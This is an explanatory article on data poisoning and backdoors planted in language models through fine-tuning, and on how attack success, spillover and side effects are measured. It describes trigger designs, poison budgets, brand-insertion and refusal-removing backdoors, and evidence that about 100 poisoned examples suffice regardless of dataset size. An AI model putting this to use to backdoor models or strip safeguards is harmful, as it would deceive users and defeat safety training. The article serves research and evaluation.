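# Targeted output manipulation through fine-tuning of language models, and how it is measured

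## What it means to manipulate chosen outputs through fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and its developers usually train it in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model a general command of language. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset, then changes how the model behaves, such as by turning a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. An attacker who controls part of the fine-tuning can also use it for targeted manipulation, which means making the model give outputs the attacker wants on inputs the attacker picks, while it behaves normally elsewhere. For example, a chatbot might disparage one company's products but answer every other question as before.

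Fine-tuning can also cause alignment breakage, a general loss of refusals, honesty or other trained values that isn't tied to any particular input or output. Targeted manipulation and alignment breakage can both start from a handful of bad training examples, and writers on AI security often treat them together. They need different tests, though, because a model that has lost its refusals will fail an ordinary safety evaluation, while one that misbehaves only when a particular product comes up will probably pass.

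### Kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model an input together with the answer it should give, and raises the probability of that answer. When the inputs are requests in ordinary language, researchers call this instruction tuning. Instruction-tuning datasets are small. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) contrasts pre-training on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) with instruction tuning, which uses on the order of 10,000 conversations. A few hundred altered examples would make up several per cent of a dataset that size.

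Preference learning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, one marked as better, so that its answers become more like the better ones. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. An attacker who can label pairs may therefore teach the reward model to favour a bad answer whenever some feature is present, and the language model then learns this behaviour from the reward model's scores.

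LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which numbers in the network change, and it works with either kind of training. It keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Anyone with an open model can therefore fine-tune it with modest computing resources, and people can share the added matrices separately as a small file.

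### Who can interfere

An attacker who contributes data has the least control over fine-tuning but probably the easiest access. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers build instruction datasets partly from material that users submit. For example, the FLAN collection aggregates numerous open-source datasets, and OpenAI drew on examples that people entered in its browser playground. Attackers can also contribute through crowd-sourcing projects that let volunteers sign up anonymously. Such an attacker cannot alter the training run and may never see the model, but does choose the content of the poisoned examples (training examples inserted or altered to teach the behaviour) and, within limits, the poison budget, which is their number or their share of the training set. Because a curator may look at the poisoned answers,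 researchers often require them to read as sensible replies, which they call the clean-label setting.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) models a user who downloads a trained network from an online repository and adapts it to her own task. The network's supplier has full control over the original training but no control over how the user adapts it, so the manipulation has to survive that adaptation.

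Whoever does the fine-tuning has the fewest constraints. In the outsourcing case that Gu and colleagues described, the user sends a network design and a training set to a contractor, gets weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches a threshold. As long as the weights meet that threshold, the contractor may add examples, change the training settings or set weights by hand. The buyer's check is even weaker for a chatbot, which has no single accuracy figure to compare with a threshold. The party that wants the manipulation may also be the model's owner. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* mentions that owners could deliberately use the same methods to insert advertising.

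### How poisoned examples create the behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the answers in the training set. With poisoned examples in the mix, the loss has two parts:

L(θ) = − Σ (clean examples) log p(y | x; θ) − Σ (poisoned examples) log p(y\* | x\*; θ)

Here x is an ordinary input and y is its proper answer. The poisoned input is x\*, and y\* is an answer that shows the target behaviour, which is the output the attacker wants, such as a name, a stance, a refusal or a command. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total.

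Minimising the poisoned part of the loss raises the probability of y\*. Because all inputs share one set of weights, this alone would also make the target behaviour more likely on many other inputs. The clean examples counteract this by training the model to give the proper answer to ordinary inputs. Over many steps, the two effects largely cancel wherever clean and poisoned inputs look alike. They do not cancel for features that the poisoned inputs share and the clean ones lack, so the updates tie those features to the target behaviour. Such a feature is called a trigger, and a manipulated behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present is called a backdoor.

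The same number of poisoned examples can produce a weak general tendency or a behaviour that appears almost only in response to a trigger, depending on whether their inputs share a feature that clean inputs lack. Suppose that 5% of the examples carry the target behaviour and that nothing in their inputs sets them apart. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the target behaviour a probability of about 5% on every input of that kind. If all the poisoned inputs instead contain a phrase that no clean input contains, the loss is lowest when the probability is close to 100% with the phrase and close to zero without it. Real training stops short of either minimum.

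*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), gives a similar account and adds that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples without doing noticeably worse on normal ones. However, the model ties the behaviour to whatever separates poisoned examples from clean ones, which may be broader than the attacker intended. If the poisoned inputs all name one politician and the clean ones name none, the model may react to politicians in general. Clean examples about other politicians would correct this, so the choice of clean examples matters as well as their number. The link between the trigger and the behaviour also need not be visible in the poisoned text. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) reports poisoned examples that shared no words with the trigger phrase but still made a classifier err on it.

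Gu and colleagues define the attacker's aim in a way that also applies to language models. Let P(x) be 1 if an input has the trigger and 0 otherwise. Whenever P(x) = 1, the model must give the attacker's chosen output l(x), which must differ from what an honestly trained model would give. The model's accuracy on the user's validation data must also stay above a threshold. Experimenters now call the honestly trained model a clean control. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model outputs l(x).

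### Four combinations of input and output

Targeted manipulation through fine-tuning makes a model produce a specific output on chosen inputs, rather than affecting all inputs or causing a general loss of alignment.

| | A specific output | A general loss of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen inputs** | Targeted manipulation: a dialogue model turns negative when one brand of phone comes up | Triggered loss of refusals: a secret phrase makes the model comply with any harmful request |
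| **All inputs** | Always-on bias: an assistant works a restaurant chain into answers on unrelated subjects | Alignment breakage: the model stops refusing harmful requests altogether |

The phone example comes from *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, which describes a language model fine-tuned on poisoned dialogue data. The model produced negative sentences when its input contained the product's name. The attacker and the model owner could both define success in advance, and anyone who knew the name could check whether the attack had worked.

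When a trigger makes a model stop refusing requests, the attacker chooses when the model misbehaves but not what it says. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a poisoned word or phrase that acts as a "universal jailbreak", an input that bypasses the model's refusals for any request. This attack combines a backdoor's trigger with the effects of alignment breakage, so the model looks well behaved to an evaluator who doesn't know the phrase.

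The restaurant chain is the main example in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. Its attack, AutoPoison, replaces the original training answers with ones that a second language model has written to mention a brand naturally, and leaves the instructions unchanged. The experimenters drew from a random pool of 5,200 examples in a training set of 52,000, poisoned between 1% and 10% of the whole set, and tested the models on about 15,000 instructions that people had written for another dataset. Mentions of the brand rose with the poisoned share. Because the poisoned instructions were a random sample, no feature of the input marked them out and the bias could appear on any input, although the paper describes changing behaviour "in targeted situations". A second version taught models to decline harmless questions and give plausible reasons. This is also a specific output on all inputs,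 but it is a borderline case in the table because it exaggerates a trained safety behaviour instead of creating a new one.

The simplest form of alignment breakage is further training that removes a model's refusals or other built-in safeguards, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. Alignment breakage also includes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer leads it to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

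Surveys do not always distinguish these cases. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists poisoning and harmful fine-tuning as separate attacks, then defines both in one sentence as injecting malicious samples to cause targeted misbehaviour. This definition fits the left-hand column of the table well but is a poor description of a model that has simply stopped refusing.

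### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase. If the phrase is rare, hardly anyone will type it by accident, so the attacker or an accomplice has to put it into the input. This gives the attacker close control over when the behaviour appears, but it requires access to the deployed model or to a document the model will read.

A semantic trigger activates the behaviour when a certain subject, person or situation comes up, whatever the wording. *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work that steered a model's sentiment on topics such as abortion. The victims supply the trigger themselves by asking about the subject, so the attacker needs no access after training. The boundaries of a semantic trigger are less clear than those of a fixed phrase. A question about abortion law may or may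 not activate the behaviour, depending on how the model has generalised from the training data.

In task-level poisoning, the kind of task is the trigger, so any request for a poem, for example, sets off the target behaviour. Xu, Ma and colleagues come close to this in *Instructions as Backdoors*. They poisoned only the instructions, about 1,000 tokens in all, and left the data items and their labels unchanged. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on four common language datasets. However, a model that reacts to a poisoned instruction may have learned its wording rather than the task, and the only way to distinguish the two is to test the same task in different words.

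As the trigger widens from a phrase to a topic to a kind of task, a targeted manipulation affects a larger share of ordinary use and comes to resemble an always-on bias. The two rows of the table are therefore better understood as ends of a scale than as separate categories. An attacker who widens the trigger reaches more users but runs a higher risk that one of them will notice.

### The same cases in NIST's taxonomy

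The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks mainly by what the attacker controls and which property of the system the attack violates. The table above classifies them by the resulting behaviour, so its categories only partly match NIST's.

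For predictive systems such as image classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four kinds of poisoning. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a small number of chosen samples, and a variant called subpopulation poisoning does so for every sample that shares certain features. Backdoor poisoning makes the model respond to a pattern in the input. Model poisoning is defined by its method, which is to modify the model directly, and it can produce any of these effects.

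In this vocabulary, most targeted manipulation of language models is backdoor poisoning, despite the word "targeted". Semantic and task-level triggers fit that category less well. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data. An attacker needs that control to insert a secret phrase, but not when the trigger is a topic that users raise unprompted. Attacks of the second kind seem closer to subpopulation poisoning. In their chapter on generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues use a trigger word that causes bad summaries as an example of targeted poisoning and a trigger phrase that unlocks harmful answers as an example of a backdoor, although both would be backdoors by the definitions in their glossary.

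An always-on bias does not fit clearly into any of the four poisoning categories. It affects all inputs, as availability poisoning does, but a model that recommends hamburgers in fluent prose is still usable. It does fit the broader category of integrity violation, in which an attacker makes a system produce output that serves the attacker's aims. Fine-tuning circumvention falls outside the poisoning categories. Vassilev and colleagues list it among the things an attacker can do with control over a model's weights, gained through open release or a public fine-tuning service, and its purpose is usually misuse. The user is normally the victim of targeted manipulation, but circumvention often deceives nobody, because the person who removes the refusals is the one who wants the answers.

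### History

Poisoning is older than language models. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Backdoor poisoning began in 2017 with *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that lost less than 1% accuracy on ordinary images but mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a sticker was present. After retraining on Swedish signs, it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger appeared. The attacker in that work ran the training, and the output was a label from a short list. In 2023, Wan and colleagues extended the idea to instruction-tuned language models, with an attacker who only contributes examples. Their paper, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed that an association learned on some tasks carries over to others. The model learned to treat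 a film character's name as positive, then classified insulting text as harmless if it contained the name. Qiang and colleagues found that this attack needed as few as 100 poisoned examples, 1% of the training data. However, its outputs were wrong labels or nonsense such as single characters, which a user might well notice. AutoPoison, from the same year, instead produced fluent answers that served a commercial or obstructive purpose. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, 10% poisoned data raised perplexity (how improbable a text is under a reference model, a rough guide to fluency) only from 2.55 to 2.78. Larger models in the same family were more prone to brand insertion, although the newer Llama 2 resisted it better than two older models of similar size when the poisoned share was 5% or less. Vassilev and colleagues cite later attacks that switch off refusals or make coding assistants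 suggest insecure code. They also cite backdoors that persist through a user's own fine-tuning and through added safety training, whereas the *BadNets* backdoor only partly survived retraining.

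## How success, precision and side effects are counted

For nearly every measure of targeted manipulation, a tester gives a model a set of inputs and calculates the share of outputs that show the target behaviour. The formulas below write this share as H(model, inputs). The measures differ in which model is tested and which inputs are used. Targeted inputs contain the trigger, non-targeted inputs don't, and near-trigger inputs contain a similar but incorrect version of it, such as a misspelt trigger phrase. "Clean" means the clean control.

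| Measure | Formula | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | H(poisoned, targeted) | Taking a few striking outputs for a dependable effect |
| Corrected success | H(poisoned, targeted) − H(clean, targeted) | Crediting the attack with outputs that an honest model gives anyway |
| Spillover rate | H(poisoned, non-targeted) | Mistaking a general bias for a targeted one |
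| Stealthiness score | 1 minus the absolute difference between H(poisoned, non-targeted) and H(clean, non-targeted) | Blaming the attack for ordinary mentions of the target |
| Clean accuracy | 1 − H(poisoned, non-targeted) | The same mistake as the spillover rate |
| Near-trigger accuracy | 1 − H(poisoned, near-trigger) | Assuming that only the exact trigger works |
| Capability change | Benchmark score (poisoned) − benchmark score (clean) | Overlooking damage to the model's general abilities |

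### Success and its baseline

An ASR of 30% may mean a great deal or nothing, depending on how often an honest model does the same thing. If the target behaviour is to mention an animal and the task is to write a poem, many outputs will count as hits without any poisoning. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, a benchmark for poisoned preference data, therefore subtract a baseline:

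attack success = f(trigger) − f(clean)

Here f is how often a target entity, such as a company or a politician, appears in the model's answers. Only the first mention in each answer counts, so an answer that names a company five times counts once. The clean figure comes from a model trained with identical settings on unpoisoned data. The formulas use a single figure for this clean model. A stricter test runs the clean model both with and without the trigger, because the trigger's wording can change what even a clean model writes about.

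Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) use the uncorrected ASR in *PoisonForge*, a benchmark of task-level poisoning. They report that before fine-tuning, their models never mentioned the target entities on non-targeted tasks. This gives a baseline for spillover but not for ASR, which is measured on the targeted tasks. Those tasks are poems and stories, where chance mentions of a year or an animal seem most likely.

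### Precision

The spillover rate helps distinguish targeted manipulation from an always-on bias, which would appear about equally often on targeted and non-targeted inputs. It depends heavily on the inputs chosen. If the target is poems and the non-targeted set is arithmetic problems, spillover will be close to zero even if the attack is crude.

Fu and colleagues measure the same property with their stealthiness score:

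stealthiness = 1 − |f(no trigger) − f(clean)|

Because of the absolute value, a model also loses points if it mentions the entity less often than the clean control. When the target is rare, a poisoned model can mention it many times more often than normal and still score well. In the test split of one dataset that Fu and colleagues used, only 2 of 8,552 preferred answers mention Tesla, one of their target entities. If a clean model mentions Tesla about that often, a poisoned model could name it in 1% of its ordinary answers, over forty times the normal rate, and still score 99%.

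They also multiply average success by average stealthiness to get one overall figure, which depends almost entirely on success. If success is 68% and the clean control produces no ordinary mentions, a tenfold rise in spillover, from 0.4% to 4%, would lower the overall figure only from 67.7% to 65.3%.

"Clean accuracy" has two meanings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of untriggered outputs that do not show the target behaviour, which is one minus the spillover rate. In work on classifiers, including *BadNets*, the corresponding measure is ordinary accuracy, the share of correct answers. A model that never showed the target behaviour but answered every untriggered question wrongly would score 100% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

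The untriggered inputs must also be ones on which the target behaviour could appear. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. Clean accuracy is informative there only if the untriggered inputs are also harmful requests, because harmless questions don't test whether the model refuses.

Near-trigger accuracy measures how specific a trigger is. Souly and colleagues replace the trigger with a similar-looking but distinct one and count the outputs in which the model behaves normally. In one of their pretraining experiments, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but somewhat lowered near-trigger accuracy, so a test without near triggers would have missed the drop. For a semantic trigger such as one politician's name, the near inputs would be questions about other politicians. For a task-level trigger such as poems, they might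 be requests for song lyrics. How to interpret the result depends on the attacker's aim, since a response to a variant may be a failure of precision for one attacker but useful to another who wants the manipulation to affect more inputs.

### Side effects

Benchmark scores show whether poisoning has damaged the model in general. To isolate the effect of the poison, the models being compared must have had the same fine-tuning apart from the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues compare models fine-tuned with and without poisoned data. Sun and colleagues compare each poisoned model with the original model before any fine-tuning, so their figures also include the effect of the 1,000 ordinary training examples. Across their 12 models and three benchmarks, the mean absolute change was 1.0 percentage point, and 16 of the 36 scores rose. Chance alone would make an average of absolute changes greater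 than zero. On a test of 1,200 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

A paired analysis makes this comparison more sensitive. Two versions of a model mostly get the same questions right, so the tester can look at the questions on which they differ instead of comparing two averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluation, recommends question-level differences for this reason. Even a precise result on a multiple-choice benchmark shows only that the model's general abilities are intact, not that it is free of manipulation.

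An attack can also harm the triggered answers in ways the attacker did not intend. Fu and colleagues call an attack localised if it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged when the trigger is present. They had a language model compare answers from poisoned and clean models with the preferred answers in the dataset, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A large gap between the two models' win rates indicates poor locality. Each comparison used 100 queries, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±10 points, and only large gaps are informative.

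### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives a poisoned model 500 targeted inputs, and 350 of the outputs mention the target entity. The clean control mentions it in 10 outputs on the same inputs. The poisoned model mentions it in 2 of 500 outputs on non-targeted inputs.

| Quantity | Hits | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 350 of 500 | 70% | 66% to 74% |
| Clean control, targeted inputs | 10 of 500 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
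| Corrected success | 350 − 10 | 68 points | 64 to 72 points |
| Spillover rate | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.11% to 1.45% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The three intervals for single rates in the table are Wilson intervals. If p is the observed rate, n the number of outputs and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

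The more familiar formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), assumes that the observed rate is normally distributed around the true one. For the spillover rate it gives −0.15% to 0.95%, and a negative rate is impossible. With 500 outputs, this happens whenever there are one, two or three hits. With no hits, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. The familiar 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones.

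At a spillover rate of 0.4%, the model produces the target behaviour in 4,000 of every million non-targeted requests, with an interval from about 1,100 to 14,500. How this compares with the intended effect depends on how often users send targeted requests. If 1% of a million requests are targeted, the model produces the behaviour about 7,000 times where the attacker wanted it and about 4,000 times elsewhere. If only 0.1% are targeted, the figures are about 700 and 4,000, and most of the people who see the behaviour were not its targets. An attack with a rare trigger therefore needs a far lower spillover rate to stay inconspicuous. These projections assume that the test inputs resemble real requests.

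A true rate of up to about 0.6% is compatible with finding no hits in 500 outputs. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no hits is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The two-sided Wilson interval is slightly wider and reaches 0.76%. In general, the upper limit after zero hits in n outputs is about 3/n, so a tester would need about 30,000 outputs without a hit to bring the limit down to 0.01%.

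All of these intervals assume that the outputs are independent, which is often untrue. Sun and colleagues draw their 500 non-targeted inputs from 50 tasks, ten from each. If the behaviour leaks into one of those tasks, it will probably affect several of its ten outputs. When outputs in the same group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size for n outputs in groups of m is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 500 outputs carry about as much information as 135 independent ones, and zero hits would be consistent with a rate as high as about 2.2%.

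Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work in which accounting for repeated sampling made standard errors over three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each original question together with all its paraphrases. The same approach works for several answers to one prompt, or several prompts from one task.

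### How the scoring rule changes the number

The tester also needs a rule for deciding whether an output is a hit, and different rules can give different rates for the same outputs. Word matching takes the least work. Sun and colleagues search for the exact target word, or for any word on a prepared list when the target is a category such as countries in Central America. They note that this misses variants, such as "Guatemalan" when the target is "Guatemala", and may therefore understate ASR. It would also understate spillover, making the attack look more precise than it is. Lists can instead lead to overcounting, because each added word is another chance for a match the attack didn't cause, and only a clean control shows how many such matches there are.

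Word matching also doesn't measure stance, so it scores a sentence advising against a restaurant as a successful advertisement if the sentence contains the restaurant's name. Identifying praise, a refusal or a political slant requires interpretation, and researchers usually use a second language model, called a judge, for this. Souly and colleagues, for example, use GPT-4o to classify each answer as compliance or refusal.

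Judges make two kinds of error. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real hits that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-hits that it wrongly marks as hits. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these combine. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

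Their paper concerns jailbreaks, but the formula holds for any yes-or-no judge. In one example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false positives on the first system and more false negatives on the second.

The formula shows that a small FPR matters most where hits are rare. In the worked example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would turn the true spillover rate of 0.4% into a measured rate of about 1.4%, so most of the apparent spillover would be judge error. Corrected success is less affected. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the false positives cancel in the subtraction and the difference is multiplied by TPR − FPR, which reduces it from 68 points to about 61. The error rates may differ, however, because fine-tuning on poisoned answers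 may change the length or style of a model's answers as well as their content.

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting that it agrees well with human raters. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, argues that this is not enough. In simulations with numeric scores, the risk of finding a nonexistent difference was highest, for many measures of agreement, when agreement was "almost perfect". Some risk also remained with yes-or-no scores. An agreement figure describes the judge's typical performance and does not show whether its errors favour one of the models being compared.

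Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a small sample to estimate the judge's bias. In its basic form, the method takes the judge's hit rate over all outputs and adds the human rate minus the judge's rate on the labelled sample. Suppose the judge marks 70% of 500 outputs as hits. If it marks 36 of 50 randomly chosen outputs as hits and people mark 33, the correction is −6 points and the estimate becomes 64%. The interval must also allow for uncertainty in the correction. Arawjo's software gives no result with fewer than 15 human labels. The method works poorly for spillover, since 50 random outputs will probably contain no real hits when the rate is 0.4%. A person can instead read all of the few outputs that the judge flags and a sample of the rest.

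Some target behaviours are matters of degree. Fu and colleagues also test attacks that make answers less helpful or less truthful, and they score these with a reward model. They measure success as the average reward of the clean model minus that of the poisoned model with the trigger present. A fall of 20 points could mean that every answer became somewhat worse or that a fifth of them became much worse. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, Souly and colleagues measure the rise in perplexity after the trigger and treat a rise above 50 as noticeable degradation. Neither number is a share of outputs, so neither can be compared directly with an attack success rate (ASR). A tester who wants a rate can set a threshold in advance and count the answers that cross it.

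### Counting a hit in any of several samples

A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a hit on one attempt and not on the next. Some researchers sample k answers per prompt and count a success if any of them is a hit. If each answer has probability p of being a hit and the answers are independent, the resulting rate is

1 − (1 − p)^k

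With p = 8% and k = 32, the chance of no hits is 0.92^32, or about 7%, so counting any hit as a success raises the rate from 8% to about 93% for the same model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%, counted success differently for each. The 89% came from selecting the best of 392 sampled answers per prompt, while the 31% came from a single answer per prompt. If each answer to a prompt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 answers will succeed about 98% of the time.

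The 93% figure also assumes that every prompt has the same 8% rate. If half the prompts have a rate of 16% and the other half never produce a hit, the average is still 8%, but the any-of-32 rate is only about 50%. If 8% of prompts always produce a hit and the rest never do, the any-of-32 rate is also 8%. Equal rates give the highest result because extra attempts add little for prompts that already succeed and nothing for prompts that can't. A tester therefore can't convert one kind of rate into the other from the average alone.

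The tester has to apply the same counting rule to every rate in the report. Under the same assumptions, any-of-32 counting would raise the ASR in the worked example from 70% to almost 100%, but it would also raise the clean control's rate from 2% to about 48%, so corrected success would fall from 68 points to about 52. Spillover would rise from 0.4% to about 12%. Any-of-k counting is reasonable when the threat involves repeated attempts, such as an attacker who can resend a request until it works. The single-sample rate is the relevant one for a victim who asks once and reads one answer.

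### Decoding settings, random seeds and the unit of analysis

Decoding settings control how the model turns probabilities into words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling picks one at random, weighted by probability. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked. Sun and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, using three models and 16 attack designs. The average ASR was 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling. For individual designs, the ASR differed between the two methods by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

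Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar result for jailbreaks when they scored one answer at a time. The success rate stayed near 20% under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. But when they counted a prompt as a success if any of 49 samples succeeded, the rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures gave many prompts that had almost never succeeded a small chance of success and made others less likely to succeed. These changes barely moved the average, but a small chance per sample gives a larger chance of at least one success in 49. Decoding settings therefore matter much more for any-of-k rates than for single-sample rates, at least at ordinary temperatures.

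Results also vary between training runs, because two runs with the same recipe can differ in the order of examples, the random starting values of LoRA's added matrices and the choice of poisoned examples. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Sun and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark with three data seeds on three models. The median standard error across seeds was 5.1 percentage points, but a few results varied much more. For one model and one target name, the mean ASR was 63.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The error bars in their main results come from three rounds of sampling from the same trained model, so they don't include variation between seeds.

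The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim about how often one particular model misbehaves, the prompt is a suitable unit, and testing more prompts gives a more precise answer. A claim that ten poisoned examples produce a certain attack success rate applies to models that nobody has trained yet, so the proper unit is the training run. Adding prompts doesn't show how the next run would turn out, because all 500 outputs from one model come from the same training run.

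Suppose three runs have attack success rates of 62%, 70% and 78%, each measured on 500 prompts. Pooling all 1,500 outputs gives 70%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 72%. Treating the three runs as three observations gives the same average, but the interval is about 50% to 90%. The narrow interval would mislead anyone planning to train a fourth model. Adding runs would narrow the wide interval far more than adding prompts, but each run costs much more than a batch of outputs, which probably explains why few studies have many runs.

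Souly and colleagues train five models for each setting in their fine-tuning experiments and highlight the median. The median resists outliers but can hide a split result. If a backdoor takes hold in two of five runs, the median run is a failure, even though an attacker might accept a 40% chance of success. Souly and colleagues avoid this problem by also showing every run.

Testing many attack designs and reporting the best one introduces a different error, because chance inflates the highest score. Suppose 16 designs all have a true ASR of 50%, and chance differences between runs have a standard deviation of 6 points. The best of the 16 will then average about 61%. Sun and colleagues report both the mean and the maximum over 16 designs, so readers can see the gap. Rerunning the winning design with a new seed and reporting that result would remove the bias.

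Comparisons among many models need a similar correction, because each extra pair compared is another chance for a random difference to look real. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, handles this with a statistical model that estimates an effect for each language model and treats the questions as a random sample. Analysts of poisoning experiments could add the training run as a second source of random variation.

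A null test can check the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The equivalent for a manipulation test would be to train two clean controls with different seeds and calculate the "corrected success" of one against the other. If the result is 5 points, a corrected success of 6 points in a poisoned model is very weak evidence that the poisoning worked.

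### What a complete report contains

Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of over 400 papers presenting benchmarks reported any statistics, although guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute now ask for confidence intervals or corrections for judge error. In jailbreak research, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that published code often left the calculation out. They recommend that researchers define what they are measuring before they compare rates, and report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. For a test of targeted manipulation, a complete report would give:

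- the trigger and the target behaviour, with a rule for borderline outputs;
- the poison budget as both a count and a share, the training method, and how the tester chose the checkpoint;
- the ASR and the clean control's rate on the same inputs, as counts as well as percentages;
- the spillover rate and near-trigger accuracy, with a description of the inputs and the clean control's rate on each set;
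- the change in benchmark scores against the clean control, and the quality of triggered answers apart from the target behaviour;
- the scoring rule and, for a judge, its true and false positive rates on the poisoned and clean models separately;
- the decoding settings, the number of samples per input, and whether one hit among several counted as a success;
- the result of every training run, intervals calculated from the unit that the claim concerns, and the number of attack designs tried.

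The report should also come with the individual outputs and their scores, at least for researchers who can handle them safely. Readers who have only a final percentage cannot undo any-of-k counting, recalculate an interval by task or apply a different scoring rule. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

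## Experiments that vary the amount of poisoned and clean data

One hundred poisoned examples make up 10% of a training set of 1,000 but only 0.1% of a training set of 100,000. In an experiment with only one dataset size, the number and share of poisoned examples rise together, so the results can't show which one determines whether the attack succeeds. If success depends on the share, developers can dilute the poison by collecting more clean data, and attackers have to contribute more as datasets grow. If it depends on the number, a few hundred poisoned examples are about as dangerous in a large dataset as in a small one.

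### A hundredfold range of clean data

Souly and colleagues ran the main test of this question for fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. Each training set had three parts:

- ordinary instructions with helpful answers;
- harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals;
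- poisoned examples, in which a harmful request carried the trigger and the answer complied.

The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The experimenters mixed the poisoned and clean data at random, showed each model every example once, and trained five models for every combination of amounts.

The success rates for the different dataset sizes almost coincided when plotted against the number of poisoned examples. A program that searches for simple formulas summarised them as

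ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, the attack succeeds on half of the triggered requests with about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, and with about 20 in a set of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 1.7% to 0.02% between the two. If the share had decided the outcome, the larger set would have needed about 1,700 poisoned examples. The formula only summarises the range of data it came from, and the paper warns that slightly different data could have produced another equation.

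The backdoor was also precise. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests, refused all the untriggered ones, and had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. The model did lose general ability, scoring 75% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 95% for the original model. But a model fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have caused the loss. Each score comes from 100 questions.

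Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, although this model needed more poisoned examples to reach a high ASR. They could not tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models. They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Most data points in this experiment come from two or three runs, and some at the largest size come from only one.

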